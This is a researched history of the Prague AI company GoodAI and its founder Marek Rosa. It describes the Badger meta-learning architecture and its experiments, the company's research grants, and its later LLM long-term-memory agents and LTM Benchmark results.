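# GoodAI and Marek Rosa, 2020 to 2025

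## GoodAI at the end of 2019 and its Badger design

GoodAI is a company in Prague that works towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI), meaning AI that can learn and do the range of intellectual tasks that people can. Its founder and chief executive, Marek Rosa, is a Slovak programmer who also founded the game studio Keen Software House, best known for *Space Engineers*. GoodAI began in January 2014 as a research team inside the studio. Rosa (2015) said the funding was $10 million of his own money in *Introducing our general artificial intelligence project with my personal $10M investment*, and TNW's *Meet the man searching for an A.I. that will solve everything* (2015) repeated the figure after an interview with him. In July 2015, Rosa presented the team as the studio's sister company in *Announcing GoodAI*.

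In February 2017 GoodAI launched the General AI Challenge, a public contest for which it pledged $5 million in prizes over several years. Quartz covered the launch. Entrants in the first round had to build agents capable of gradual learning, which Rosa (2017), in *First round of General AI Challenge just launched*, described as using existing skills to learn new ones more efficiently. The round ran until August 2017 and drew 13 submissions. No agent solved all the test tasks and the jury chose no winner, but four finalists shared $7,000 (Rosa, 2017, *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge*). The second round, on how to avoid the pitfalls of a race to build AGI, ran from 18 January to 18 May 2018, according to GoodAI's *Round results*. It drew 59 entries, and Rosa (2018), in *Solving the AI Race finalists*, announced $15,000 for six of them, which brought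 the total paid out over the two rounds to $22,000.

### The Badger design

By the end of 2019 GoodAI had more than 30 researchers, engineers and consultants. On 4 December, Rosa (2019) announced a new line of research in *Badger architecture and learning procedure*. He wrote that after five years of trying one approach after another, the team had realised it wanted an agent (a system that takes in observations and chooses actions) that could adapt quickly to new tasks. *BADGER* (Rosa, Afanasjeva and colleagues, 2019), a technical report released to start a discussion and find recruits, set out the design. The design is named after the honey badger, which has a reputation for solving problems far outside its usual surroundings.

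The design uses meta-learning, which trains a system to get better at learning new tasks. In ordinary machine learning, an engineer picks the learning algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, and the algorithm adjusts a network's weights until the network does one task well. In meta-learning, the training process searches for the learning algorithm itself.

A Badger agent consists of many experts, which are small modules with their own memories. All the experts in an agent follow the same rule, called the expert policy, when they update their memories and send each other messages. The policy is usually a neural network, though the team was also trying to write one by hand. GoodAI had already used the word "expert" in *ToyArchitecture* (Vítků, Dluhoš and colleagues, 2019) for the units in a hierarchy. The designers decided beforehand how those units worked, which part of the input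 each received and how many states it could have, whereas in Badger training determines how an expert works.

Training happens in an outer loop, which searches for a good expert policy by adjusting its weights over many tasks. Inside it runs an inner loop, the agent's working life, in which the weights stay fixed and the agent can learn only by changing its memories and passing messages. Rosa and colleagues describe this in prose. In symbols, which are a gloss on their description and not their notation, expert i does the following at each step of the inner loop:

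(new hᵢ, mᵢ) = π(hᵢ, xᵢ, Mᵢ; θ)

Here hᵢ is the expert's memory, xᵢ is what it observes in the outside world, Mᵢ is the messages it has received from other experts, and mᵢ is the message it sends. The policy is π and its weights are θ, which has no index i because all the experts share the same weights. Their memory, observations and messages differ. The experts may exchange messages several times before the agent acts.

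The outer loop then looks for

θ_best = argmin_θ E[L(τ, θ)]

where τ is a task from the training collection, L(τ, θ) measures how badly the agent did over a whole inner loop on that task, E is the average over tasks, and argmin picks the weights for which that average is smallest. One round of training therefore goes like this. Draw a task, give the experts their starting memories, let them exchange messages and act for a number of steps, and score the result. Only then change θ, either by gradient descent through the whole run or by an evolutionary search that tries variants and keeps the better ones. The score should reward fast adaptation, so weights that make the agent a quick learner win out over weights that merely suit one task.

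The weights θ never change after training. The agent still receives feedback from the world, but only as an input, like any other observation. The feedback doesn't have to be a proper error measure; it can be a reward, a correct answer or a hint, as long as it is relevant to what the outer loop scores.

The larger aim was lifelong learning, also called continual learning, which means learning one task after another while keeping and reusing what was learned before. *Badger Architecture*, GoodAI's standing page on the project, names "modular life-long learning" as Badger's key principle. The report lists gradual learning, including the avoidance of forgetting, among the things the team had yet to produce evidence for in December 2019.

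### Why one policy for every expert

The experts share a single small set of weights, which has no room for the solutions to all the training tasks. If each expert had its own weights, Rosa and colleagues thought, the outer loop would most likely write those solutions into them, a piece in each expert. Such an agent might do well in training but be of little use on anything new. They hoped the shared weights would instead hold a general way of coordinating, so that the solution to any particular task would have to form in the memories during the inner loop.

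Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020) made a closely related argument from outside GoodAI in *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*. A plain recurrent network, which feeds its own state back into itself at every step, has N values of memory for N units but on the order of N² weights, so a network of 1,000 units has about a million weights and a thousand memory values. The weights that encode the learning rule are far too numerous for the small memory that holds what it learns, and the network tends to memorise tasks. Kirsch and Schmidhuber reversed the ratio by replacing each weight of an ordinary network with a tiny recurrent network. All the tiny networks shared the same parameters but kept their own states, so about 2,400 parameters governed about 257,200 state values.

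Their system learned to learn on one dataset and could then learn on another, for example from handwritten digits (MNIST) to pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST), with no explicit gradient calculation at test time. In the published update, each tiny network computes a new state from its old state and incoming messages, using a function shared by all the networks. This is very nearly the expert update above. The result is good evidence for the principle of few shared weights and much separate memory, but it does not show that GoodAI's own experts had learned anything so general.

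Shared weights were also meant to let an agent grow. Because θ does not depend on the number of experts, adding one, either as a copy of an existing expert or as a fresh one, gives the agent more memory and computing capacity without another round of the outer loop. In a standard network, extra units would need new weights and more training. In the procedure Rosa and colleagues sketched, they would train the policy over many environments, fix it, let the agent begin to adapt to a new environment, and then add experts to which the existing ones could pass some of their work.

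However, the number of channels grows much faster than the number of experts. If every expert can write to every other, 10 experts have 90 one-way channels and 100 experts have 9,900. The team therefore wanted experts to choose their partners according to the task. While working toward this, it tried several ways of connecting them, from fixed connections to random ones.

A more basic difficulty follows from the update rule. If two experts start with the same memory and keep receiving the same observations and messages, they stay identical, because the policy gives both the same new memory and the same outgoing message at each step. Adding more such experts therefore contributes nothing. Rosa and colleagues call this problem "module collapse". They had tested random starting memories, different inputs for different experts, an identifying label for each expert, and regularisation (an extra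 term in the training objective, here one that favours diversity), but they still regarded the problem as open.

### The guessing game

The main experiment was a number-guessing game. In the basic version, an agent made of three experts with fixed wiring between them has to output three hidden numbers. Only one of the experts receives the error signal, which measures how close the agent's output came after each attempt.

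That expert is A here, and the others are B and C. At the first step the memories hold no information about the hidden numbers, so the output is a guess. A receives the error, updates its memory and sends out messages. B and C get information about the error only through these messages, so their response to it has to depend on what A sends. The experts then produce a new output and A receives a new error. The difference between the two errors indicates whether the last change helped, much as in the children's game of hot and cold. The run ends after 20 steps. A new run has new hidden numbers but the same weights, so success in it has to come from memories and messages.

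The team trained the agent on this game with two different objectives. When the objective was to be right at the last step, the output swung back and forth and then hit the target at step 20. This makes sense in terms of the outer loop, because wandering in steps 1 to 19 isn't penalized if L counts only the error at step 20. When the objective was to reach the target as fast as possible, the output headed for the hidden numbers and stayed there. The same three-expert design learned these two different search strategies without either being programmed.

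This shows adaptation with fixed weights, and that the messages mattered, since two of the experts had no direct access to the error. But the agent learns only three numbers within a run, and the outer loop had already trained the weights to search for them on the same game.

Fixed wiring also ties the agent to a fixed number of outputs. Rosa and colleagues therefore gave each output an address and let the experts send values to addresses by attention, a mechanism from Transformer networks by which a unit weighs which items to read from or write to. Adding an output then only requires adding an address, and researchers can train an agent on one number of hidden values and test it on another.

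The team trained the attention version in stages. For the first 10,000 batches, of 50 games each, the agent guessed three numbers and the addresses changed only once every 2,000 batches. After that, every game had random addresses. The team saved a copy of the agent at 150,000 batches, trained it on six numbers for 50,000 more, and then trained it for another 100,000 on three to six numbers, with 5 to 40 experts.

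The tests used up to ten numbers and compared the agents with two baselines, pure chance and an agent that sends the average of the hidden numbers to every address. The copy trained only on three numbers did best on three, but it also beat both baselines on other counts. The agent with mixed training did quite well on smaller counts and kept some advantage up to ten. Its accuracy fell as the count rose past six, though it still did better than if it had ignored the additional numbers. Both baselines are easy to beat, and the team did not compare the agents with a standard optimisation method or a rival meta-learner. It had also not yet run its planned tests on standard AI datasets.

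The slow start was essential. When the team skipped the stage with nearly fixed addresses, training got stuck in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. The agent computed the average of the hidden numbers and sent it everywhere, so for 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 it would answer 0.5 three times. When the team cut the stage short, training got stuck in a different local optimum, with a loss of about 0.3 on three numbers. This is a little worrying for the larger plan. The outer loop was meant to automate the search for a learning algorithm, but even for a game this small, the search succeeded only after people had found the right order for the tasks.

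In one experiment, the team trained an agent to repeat its inputs, with a hot-or-cold signal also available. The agent came to rely on the signal instead, and learned a more general method, similar to triangulation, for finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. In another task, related to the guessing game, final performance kept improving as the number of experts rose, even beyond the number used in training. Rosa and colleagues mention this second result only in passing and give no figures, but it is the most direct support they offer for the idea that an agent can grow without retraining.

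### The authors' own criticisms

Rosa and colleagues added a section of criticisms to the report. The most serious is that the search may never converge on a proper expert policy. The space of possible policies could be too large and irregular, and each candidate building block is a whole neural network, which takes far more compute to run than a single neuron. They reply that the alternative, training one large network and waiting for a similar modular structure to emerge, might be even less feasible. That reply is persuasive only to readers who already believe such modularity is necessary.

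They also concede that the outer loop requires a lot of computation. Every evaluation of a policy involves a complete inner loop with all its exchanges of messages, which they estimate could easily multiply the computation by 100 to 1,000. They answer that all meta-learning has this problem, and that using 1,000 times the usual computation once is worthwhile if it makes everybody's later training 5% faster. At 5% per run, the savings would equal the initial computation after 20,000 runs of the usual size. But this presupposes a policy general enough for other people to use on their own tasks, which the team did not yet have.

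Long inner loops also make the weights harder to train, because the training signal has to travel back through every step and every exchange of messages. The authors suggest that evolutionary methods, which don't send a signal back this way, or future advances in optimisation could help. They leave one objection unanswered, that it may be impossible to merge specialised policies, such as one trained for gradual learning and one for image recognition, into a single general policy.

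A reader of Rosa's blog, who signed as Maciej M. and had once designed expert systems, objected that Badger was a new version of the blackboard architecture, an older design in which many modules cooperate through a common store of messages. Rosa answered that people write the rules of such systems by hand, whereas Badger's outer loop learns how its experts coordinate. The reader's deeper objection was that people set most of their own criteria for success as they go along, and that a system cannot do the same if its designers specify those criteria beforehand. Rosa granted that the outer loop needs some objective, which for Badger was the time the agent takes to adapt to new tasks. He said he believed that training could produce experts that generate further criteria of their own, but the 2019 experiments did not test this.

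Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that all the prototypes ran on simplified "toy-tasks", with up to about 100 experts. They write that the trained policies were most likely "coding very task-specific properties" and would not scale beyond the training tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the references to generalisation and scalability in the report's own summary. It also fits poorly with the argument for shared weights, which were meant to keep task-specific solutions out of the policy. The guessing game showed that one shared policy can support adaptation, but not that sharing makes the policy general.

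A learning algorithm trained on toy tasks can still work on harder ones. In July 2020, Oh, Hessel and colleagues at DeepMind published *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Like GoodAI, they were looking for a learning algorithm that would carry over from one domain to another. They found a learning rule by training on toy tasks, mostly small grid worlds, and then used it to train agents on Atari video games that had played no part in its discovery, with respectable results. GoodAI had not shown such transfer with Badger.

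GoodAI introduced the design to other researchers on 12 December, at a meetup it held in Vancouver during the NeurIPS machine-learning conference (GoodAI, 2019). More than 100 people came. By then, Rosa had said that he would double his yearly funding of the company, that he planned to hire ten more researchers in 2020, and that a third round of the General AI Challenge would focus on Badger. He thought the biggest bottleneck was the number of hypotheses the team still had to develop and test.

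## Badger research and the grants programme, 2020 to 2022

In 2020 GoodAI's researchers returned to several problems that the 2019 report had left open, beginning with how hard Badger agents were to train. Šimánek (2020), in *Trainability of Badger*, looked for the cause in a small version called Micro-Badger, in which every expert is a recurrent network and the connections between experts are random. The task was again the guessing game, and the only feedback was a single mean squared error over all the hidden numbers. During training the error stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped. The agent first output only zeros, then gave the same non-zero answer for every hidden number, and then learned the numbers one by one.

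Šimánek attributed this mostly to symmetry. At the start of training the experts are interchangeable. So are the hidden numbers, because reducing the error on one lowers the total as much as reducing it on another. Gradient descent therefore favours none of these equivalent routes, and the agent drifts at random until something breaks the symmetry. Measurements of mutual information, which is how much one expert's memory reveals about another's, supported this explanation, since learning sped up only once the experts had become more different. Giving each expert its own weights in the output removed the first flat stretch, but also imposed a diversity that the outer loop was supposed to learn.

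The analysis also weakened the case for improving agents by adding experts. In the guessing game, each new expert contributed less new information than the one before, and past a certain number, extra experts only slowed training. The 2019 report mentioned a related task where performance kept rising with the number of experts, so the benefit probably depends on the task.

Vítků (2020), in *Benefits of modular approach*, had more success with growth. Each segment of a simulated two-dimensional robot arm had its own expert, which took the segment's position and the target as input and controlled one joint. On a five-segment arm, when the experts didn't exchange messages, those with shared weights ended up further from the target than either one large network or five experts with separate weights. These shared-weight experts could not identify which part of the arm they were in. But only the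 shared policy could transfer to an arm of a different length without retraining, which was one of the reasons for sharing weights.

In a harder version, some arms branched and each tip had its own target. Only the expert at the tip could see that target, so the experts had to exchange messages. Vítků trained them on robots with 8 segments. On branching robots, they did better when messages passed only between neighbouring segments than when every expert received messages from all the others, because the local wiring kept messages about different targets separate. The policy with local messages still performed reasonably well on robots with 30 segments. A simple procedure could also find the wiring. It moved one segment at a time at random, recorded which other experts' observations changed, and let the moving segment's expert receive messages from those experts. The resulting wiring worked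 about as well as wiring that followed the robot's skeleton.

This is GoodAI's clearest evidence that a shared policy can run an agent much larger than the one it was trained on, although Vítků showed the 30-segment result in an animation and gave no scores. It is evidence about control more than learning, because the experts applied a skill from training to a new body and did not have to learn a new kind of task in the inner loop.

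Andersson (2020), in *Learning in Badger experts improves with episodic memory*, tried to make the inner loop easier. A recurrent network has to learn what to remember while it learns what to do, and a Badger expert also has to learn to communicate. Andersson added a table outside the network. At every step, the expert writes a row containing its input, its internal state and a key computed from both. To recall, it computes a query, picks the rows with the most similar keys and reads a weighted sum of them. Once the table is full, new rows overwrite old ones.

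The first test was to recognise handwritten digits shown seven pixels at a time. A standard recurrent network (an LSTM) reached 90% accuracy after 20 passes through the data and then stopped improving. With the added memory it reached 94% after 20 passes and 96% after 50. This agent had a single expert, so the test did not measure cooperation between experts. In the guessing game, with several experts, the memory made training faster and more reliable, but Andersson gives no figures for this. Many rows in the added memory held nearly the same information, and training took a lot of computation and GPU memory.

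### The 2021 roadmap

On 4 June 2021 GoodAI (2021) published a research roadmap with four aims: learning to learn, lifelong learning, open-endedness (the agent keeps exploring and invents its own goals) and generalisation to problems unlike those in training. GoodAI argued that agents should invent their own goals because any fixed list of tasks eventually runs out, or has none left at a useful level of difficulty.

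The agent was to show all of these abilities in the inner loop, after training had ended. GoodAI proposed testing whether it got better at new tasks as it learned more of them, without getting dramatically worse at old ones. The tests also had to cover two ways of reusing a skill. A skill can be part of another skill, which fails if that part is lost. A skill such as reading can also be used to learn other skills, which remain even if the original is lost. The roadmap does not report any Badger agent passing such tests.

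It divides the research into automatic and manual Badger. Automatic Badger keeps the 2019 plan, though the experts may now share a few policies instead of one. Manual Badger has no outer loop. Researchers design part of the experts' behaviour by hand and start with a separate policy for each expert, though the policies may become more alike over time. This approach makes it easier to build in useful assumptions, but it starts without the single shared policy that was supposed to keep task-specific solutions out of the weights.

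### How the variants worked

Attention Badger developed the attention mechanism from the 2019 experiments. A module can produce a query (a description of the content it needs), a key (a description of the content it holds) and a value (the content it passes on). Input modules, which might each hold one pixel, produce only keys and values. Output modules produce only queries, and experts produce all three. The agent repeats the attention step until the result settles, so it can take inputs of different sizes. However, every expert's query is compared with every expert's key, so the computation still grows with the square of the number of experts. The researchers also had to set the sharpness of the attention and the length of the keys separately for each task, a drawback for a design meant to carry over to new tasks.

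Beyond-Backprop Badger was an attempt to learn the entire learning process. Some learned optimisers are given gradients and learn only how to change each weight. More general ones also learn how to send the error backward, but keep separate stages for predicting, sending back the error and updating. Beyond-Backprop Badger was meant to learn all of this without fixed boundaries between the stages, so the result could be backpropagation or something quite different.

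GoodAI's own minimal agent was still in development, so the best demonstration of Badger's central idea still came from outside the company, in Kirsch and Schmidhuber's tiny networks with shared weights. GoodAI wrote that their method "has a lot in common with Badger". The team was studying the method's properties and limitations. Future work included making training converge more reliably and finding out why the trained models underfit their data.

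Koopman Badger dealt with a known weakness of learned optimisers, which tend to work only on problems like those in training and only over short runs. It used the Koopman operator, a tool that describes a complicated non-linear process as a linear one, at the price of infinitely many dimensions. In the standard notation, if F takes the state x of a process to its next state, the operator K acts on any quantity g that one can compute from the state:

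(Kg)(x) = g(F(x))

For some quantities φ, each step of the process just multiplies the value by a fixed number λ, so φ(F(x)) = λφ(x). Such a component dies out if the size of λ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Koopman Badger treats an optimisation run as such a process, estimates these components and gives them to the learned optimiser as inputs, so the optimiser has some information about where the whole run is heading. GoodAI reported that the method generalised significantly better, even to novel tasks, and could run for much longer than the original method. The roadmap gives no figures for either claim.

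The manual approach led to Memetic Badger. A meme, in Richard Dawkins's sense, is a unit of culture that spreads by imitation. In Memetic Badger, the experts read their neighbours' messages and send their own. The designers set no measure of success, so whatever spreads survives. They expected this to produce increasingly complex memes and experts, which they would later direct towards practical tasks.

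Guttenberg and Rosa (2021), in *Bootstrapping of memetic from genetic evolution via inter-agent selection pressures*, tested the mechanism on a population of neural networks that exchanged messages while their weights evolved. When the agents' preferences influenced which messages got copied, many different memes coexisted and new ones kept appearing, but the memes neither helped nor harmed the agents on a walking task. GoodAI's *Memetic Experiments for an Open-Ended Learning Paradigm* (2021) describes this diversity as probably necessary for open-ended learning but not sufficient. It omits the walking result, which matters more than the diversity for the plan to put memes to practical use.

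The team then moved to FlatWorld, a two-dimensional world where thousands of agents competed for food. According to GoodAI's *Looking for the emergence of complex behavior through low-level rules and memetics*, each agent usually carried 5 to 10 memes, tiny neural networks of about 1,000 parameters that voted on what the agent should do. Agents could pass memes to others nearby. When an agent died, all its memes died with it, which favoured memes that worked well together. GoodAI described the resulting group behaviour as very interesting but gave no measurements, and said it hoped for more impactful results in the coming months.

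### The grants programme

GoodAI also paid outside researchers to work on these problems. On 10 August 2020, GoodAI (2020) announced a $300,000 grant fund at its Meta-Learning & Multi-Agent Learning Workshop, a private and mostly online event. GoodAI counted over 60 participants and 19 talks that week, with speakers from Google Brain, DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. Junhyuk Oh presented DeepMind's work on discovering reinforcement learning algorithms. Four other speakers, Ferran Alet, Deepak Pathak, Tomas Mikolov and Wendelin Böhmer, later took part in grant projects.

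The grants programme grew larger than its original fund. VentureBeat's *GoodAI aims to fund research on fundamental AI challenge* put the total at over $650,000 for nine projects in 2021, all of it Rosa's money. GoodAI's grants page lists a total of $900,000, about forty times what the General AI Challenge had paid out over two rounds.

Individuals and groups from any country could apply, but they had to show how their project would advance Badger. Projects were to last 12 to 24 months. GoodAI paid the grants in half-yearly instalments and required two progress reports a year. It took a non-exclusive licence to use, modify and develop all the results without limitation, which left the researchers free to use them too. GoodAI's PR manager, Will Millership, told VentureBeat that sharing the intellectual property did not necessarily mean making it completely open. The company later stopped awarding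 new grants, though it still invites speculative applications on its page.

The page lists 14 suggested topics, including recursive self-improvement, in which a system gets better at improving itself. Applicants could also propose other topics. The list does not include safety or alignment, although GoodAI describes its goal in the roadmap as safe general AI. The closest item, in a separate list of research ideas, is the question of how systems that generate their own goals could find ones that satisfy "some external intention" without explicit supervision. This is close to an alignment problem, but GoodAI presents it as a question about dynamic goals.

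Among the recipients, Pathak, at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a design very close to Badger, in which an agent, and even its environment, would be built from copies of a single reusable module. The agent would explore out of curiosity, defined as the error in its own predictions. Alet, a PhD student at MIT, wanted to solve new tasks by recombining known modules. The number of combinations grows exponentially, so GoodAI (2021) described the aim as a search that takes only polynomial time. Pauching Yap was extending a Bayesian method for learning tasks in sequence without forgetting, and planned to replace its hand-made inner-loop rule with a learned one. Böhmer's department at TU Delft received money for GPUs. He studied how much the parts of a distributed agent need to communicate, and GoodAI also took him on as a scientific adviser.

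Other grants funded research on open-endedness and theory. Mikolov wanted novelty to emerge from evolutionary algorithms that have no explicit measure of it. Lisa Soros planned a simulated chemistry whose reactions keep producing new molecules, with agents that set their own goals and receive no reward. Kai Arulkumaran planned to generate spaceships and space stations for *Space Engineers*, a game made by Rosa's studio. Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo proposed a mathematical theory of multi-agent systems with several, possibly competing, goals.

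### Two papers from the grants

GoodAI lists eight papers that came out of the programme. In one of them, Alet, Doblar and colleagues (2021), in *Noether Networks*, used meta-learning to find quantities that stay constant while a system changes, as energy does in an ideal pendulum. A predictor with weights θ first forecasts the states x̃₁ to x̃_T from a starting state x₀. A second network g then computes a quantity from each state, and the loss measures how far that quantity drifts:

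L = Σₜ |g(x₀) − g(x̃ₜ)|²

The system takes one gradient step on θ to reduce L and forecasts again. Training adjusts g so that this step brings the second forecast closer to the real data. A quantity that is the same for every state would satisfy the conservation rule trivially, but it would leave the forecast unchanged, so training does not favour it.

For physical systems with known equations, the researchers searched over formulas for g instead of training a network. From 41,460 candidates for an ideal pendulum, the method picked p² − 2.99 cos(q), where p is momentum and q is the angle. The true formula is p² − 3.00 cos(q). The prediction error fell from 0.0563 to 0.0423, practically the same as with the true formula. On a real pendulum, which loses energy to friction, the method cut the error by more than a factor of ten. On videos of objects sliding down a ramp, where g was a neural network,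 it improved all four quality measures only slightly.

The method shares Badger's two-loop structure but little else. It has no experts or messages, and its inner loop changes the weights, which Badger keeps fixed. Alet and colleagues do not cite the Badger report. They thank GoodAI among many funders, including the US National Science Foundation and Google.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, asked when a physical system counts as an agent with beliefs and goals. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent must choose actions to earn reward without seeing the full state of the world. The paper considers a machine with an internal state m that changes with its inputs and determines its output ω(m). An interpretation ψ assigns to each internal state a belief, meaning a probability distribution over hidden states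 of an imagined world. Two conditions must hold. Whenever an input arrives, the belief has to change exactly as Bayes' theorem requires. And the output has to be the best action for the current belief:

ω(m) = π*(ψ(m))

where π* is the optimal policy for the POMDP. The machine together with such an interpretation is then an agent.

The paper's working example is a machine whose state is a number between 0 and 1. It outputs action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. If one reads the number as the probability that a hidden state has the value 1, the machine solves a POMDP from the 1970s. The definition requires only consistency, so a machine with false beliefs about its surroundings can still qualify. It excludes systems that update their beliefs only approximately, which makes it hard to apply to trained neural networks. The paper doesn't mention Badger and analyses one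 system with one reward function, whereas the grant proposal was about many agents with several goals. The paper's main funding came from the John Templeton Foundation, with a further grant from GoodAI.

### Evidence beyond small tasks

None of this work shows a Badger agent succeeding beyond small tasks. The largest demonstrations were the 30-segment robots, in GoodAI's own simulator, and the FlatWorld populations, which looked for food. In May 2021 GoodAI reported that Keen Software House had used Manual Badger to evaluate ways of running *Space Engineers* computations in parallel. This practical use tested parallel computing rather than an agent's ability to learn.

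GoodAI's own questions also suggest that much was still missing. GoodAI's *Badger Seminar Summer 2021 Summary* (2021) reports that one group at a July seminar with grant recipients asked whether a society of agents could learn in ways that a single large system cannot. Another group proposed testing the hypothesis that a modular system would reach acceptable performance faster than a single large one. On its grants page, GoodAI still asks how to prove that learning on a new task happens in the inner loop, and that the learned policy has not merely fitted its training tasks. A convincing demonstration of a Badger agent would have needed to show both. GoodAI says it expects the design to scale better and need less data.

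The 2021/22 roadmap is still the newest on GoodAI's *Roadmap* page. Some of the research GoodAI funded has continued elsewhere. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) belongs to the same research programme as Biehl and Virgo's paper, but uses only a system's visible behaviour, not its internal state. *Noether's razor* (2024), on learning conserved quantities, cites *Noether Networks*. Badger's aim of using meta-learning to produce continual learning has reappeared in research on language-model agents. Jeff Clune's CV lists a 2026 paper with Xiong and Hu, *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs*, which won the best paper award at a workshop on memory for such agents. It applies meta-learning to the design of an agent's memory, whereas Badger used it to find a policy for many experts.

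## The move to language models: memory agents and the AI People game, 2022 to 2025

GoodAI began trying out large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from text and then continue or answer it, while some of its researchers were still developing Badger. Rosa had doubted that deep learning would lead to AGI, even after he saw OpenAI's GPT-2. He told Kabát (2024), in *Games Might Filter Out the Need to Try Everything in Real Life*, that GPT-3 changed everything because it could generalise beyond its training data, and that GoodAI then "shifted our focus entirely". But the shift was more gradual than he suggested, since GoodAI published its Badger roadmap in June 2021, the year after GPT-3 came out. In April 2024 Rosa wrote that the company had settled on LLM-driven game characters about three years earlier.

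The move also had a commercial reason, which Rosa explained in GoodAI's *Forbes Interview with Marek Rosa* (2023), a translation from Slovak. Two years earlier, he said, the company had been doing basic research on an architecture that could scale to AGI, and he wasn't looking for an investor. With GPT systems, it now had something to sell, which he called his real goal for GoodAI. He had set himself ten years to build AGI and thought GPT made that achievable. But if GoodAI got there, he said, it would be thanks to systems "that we didn't invent". This was a large retreat from Badger, whose outer loop was supposed to discover the learning algorithm.

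By then GoodAI had spent Rosa's original $10 million. He had put in another $2 to $4 million, and development cost about $2 million a year. He gave the interview from San Francisco, where he was looking for investors to put in $10 to $20 million. That would have lasted five to ten years at the 2023 rate of spending, but he wanted the money for expansion. He also hoped that a game he expected to release within months would become a good source of revenue. All these figures are Rosa's estimates.

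### How the memory agents worked

An LLM answers using what training has stored in its weights and the text in its context window, which holds a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. In a long conversation, the oldest messages drop out of the window and the model can no longer use them. GoodAI therefore gave its agents long-term memory (LTM), a store outside the model that the agent searches when it needs information. As in Badger's inner loop, the weights stay fixed and new knowledge goes into memory. GoodAI also kept the aim of lifelong learning.

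*Introducing GoodAI LTM Benchmark* (Castillo, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version, LTMAgent1. It cuts the conversation into overlapping chunks and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. When a new message arrives, the model writes several search queries. The agent finds chunks whose embeddings are close to those of the queries and extends each one to at least 96 tokens so that it makes sense by itself. It then copies these excerpts into the prompt with timestamps, oldest first, for the model to use in its answer. The excerpts may fill up to half of the prompt.

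Changed facts are harder, because a search can return both the old fact and the new one. If a user adds two tubes of toothpaste to a shopping list and removes one several hours later, the search is likely to return both messages. In LTMAgent1, the timestamps and the chronological order show which message came last. The agent also keeps a scratchpad, a small structured record of things the user might expect it to track, which the model can rewrite as they change.

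A simpler agent, LTMAgent2, had no scratchpad and did not write its own queries. It did worse on shopping lists, but in the harder of two tests it finished only one point behind LTMAgent1 and was much faster and cheaper. Castillo and colleagues concluded that the scratchpad mattered less than they had thought, and that much of the benefit might come from presenting memories in order with timestamps. They also noted that LLMs strongly tend to stick to what they learned in training, however much contrary information they receive, a problem that neither the timestamps nor the scratchpad fixes.

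GoodAI built the same idea into Charlie Mnemonic, an open-source personal assistant with long-term memory. In September 2024, according to Rosa's blog, GoodAI added support for Anthropic's models, search of past conversations and stored memories, and better handling of email and files. It later announced a fifth major update, with a new recall system and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model works through intermediate steps before it answers. These feature descriptions don't show how well Charlie remembered things in use.

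### The LTM Benchmark

GoodAI's researchers often tried several memory designs for the same problem and couldn't tell which worked best. Most existing tests asked a model to find something in one long document. In February 2024 GoodAI released the LTM Benchmark, which tests an agent's memory through conversation.

A program plays the user. For example, it might say that its favourite colour is blue, change its mind twice over the next few thousand tokens, and finally ask the agent what the user's favourite colour is. Between these messages it runs other tests, such as one about a shopping list, so each test serves as a distraction from the others. In other tests, the agent has to give directions in a fictional town or recall the joke it heard a certain time ago. A test's memory span is the number of tokens over which the relevant information is spread, up to the final question.

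GoodAI scored simple answers by searching for a string, such as "3" or "three", and used GPT-4 to grade more complicated ones. Besides accuracy, it computed an LTM score that multiplies the distance in tokens by the accuracy, so a half-correct answer over 10,000 tokens scores the same as a fully correct one over 5,000.

In the first results, GoodAI's own agents scored 13% higher than GPT-4-turbo when at least 10,000 tokens separated relevant messages. The agents used a context of about 8,000 tokens, compared with GPT-4-turbo's full window of 128,000, and cost less than 16% as much. The conversations ran to about 113,000 tokens, which fit in GPT-4-turbo's window, so Castillo and colleagues inferred that it was failing to pick out the relevant parts from so much text.

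The comparison was not quite even. GoodAI had designed both the memory agents and the tests. Only the memory agents saw when each message had arrived, so the plain GPT models could not work out which joke belonged to which time. Even with this information, LTMAgent1 failed all three joke tests in the longer conversations, while LTMAgent2 passed two.

In this first version, GoodAI split the tests into three conversations to stop them interfering with each other. By March it had combined all the tests into one conversation (GoodAI, *LTM Benchmark*, 2024). For the third version it chose memory spans of 120,000, 200,000 and 500,000 tokens, to see what happened as a test outgrew the context windows of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus (GoodAI, *A Standardization Release*).

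The fullest results are in *Beyond Prompts* (Castillo-Bolado, Davidson and colleagues, 2024), which the NeurIPS conference accepted for its datasets and benchmarks track. The researchers ran 11 kinds of test three times each. They averaged the three results for each kind, on a scale from 0 to 1, and added up the averages, so a perfect agent would get 11 points. The runs cost about $7,200 and took 142 hours in total. The table gives a selection of the scores. "Isolated" means one test at a time with no distractions, and the 2k column is out of 10 because the researchers left out one test that was too long for it.

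| Agent | Context limit (tokens) | Isolated | 2k span | 120k span | 200k span | 500k span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 turbo | 128,000 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 turbo + LTM | 16,384 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 200,000 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus + LTM | 16,384 | 8.7 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,000 | 8.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
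| Llama 3 70B + LTM | 8,000 | 8.4 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000,000 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 6.1 |

Mixing the tasks made them harder for most models, even over short spans. Some scores dropped much more than the "up to 1.5 points" that Castillo-Bolado and colleagues report in their conclusion. Llama 3's, for example, fell from 8.2 to 1.9. GPT-4o, which got a perfect score on a standard test of finding one sentence in a long text, did about as well here as GPT-4 turbo.

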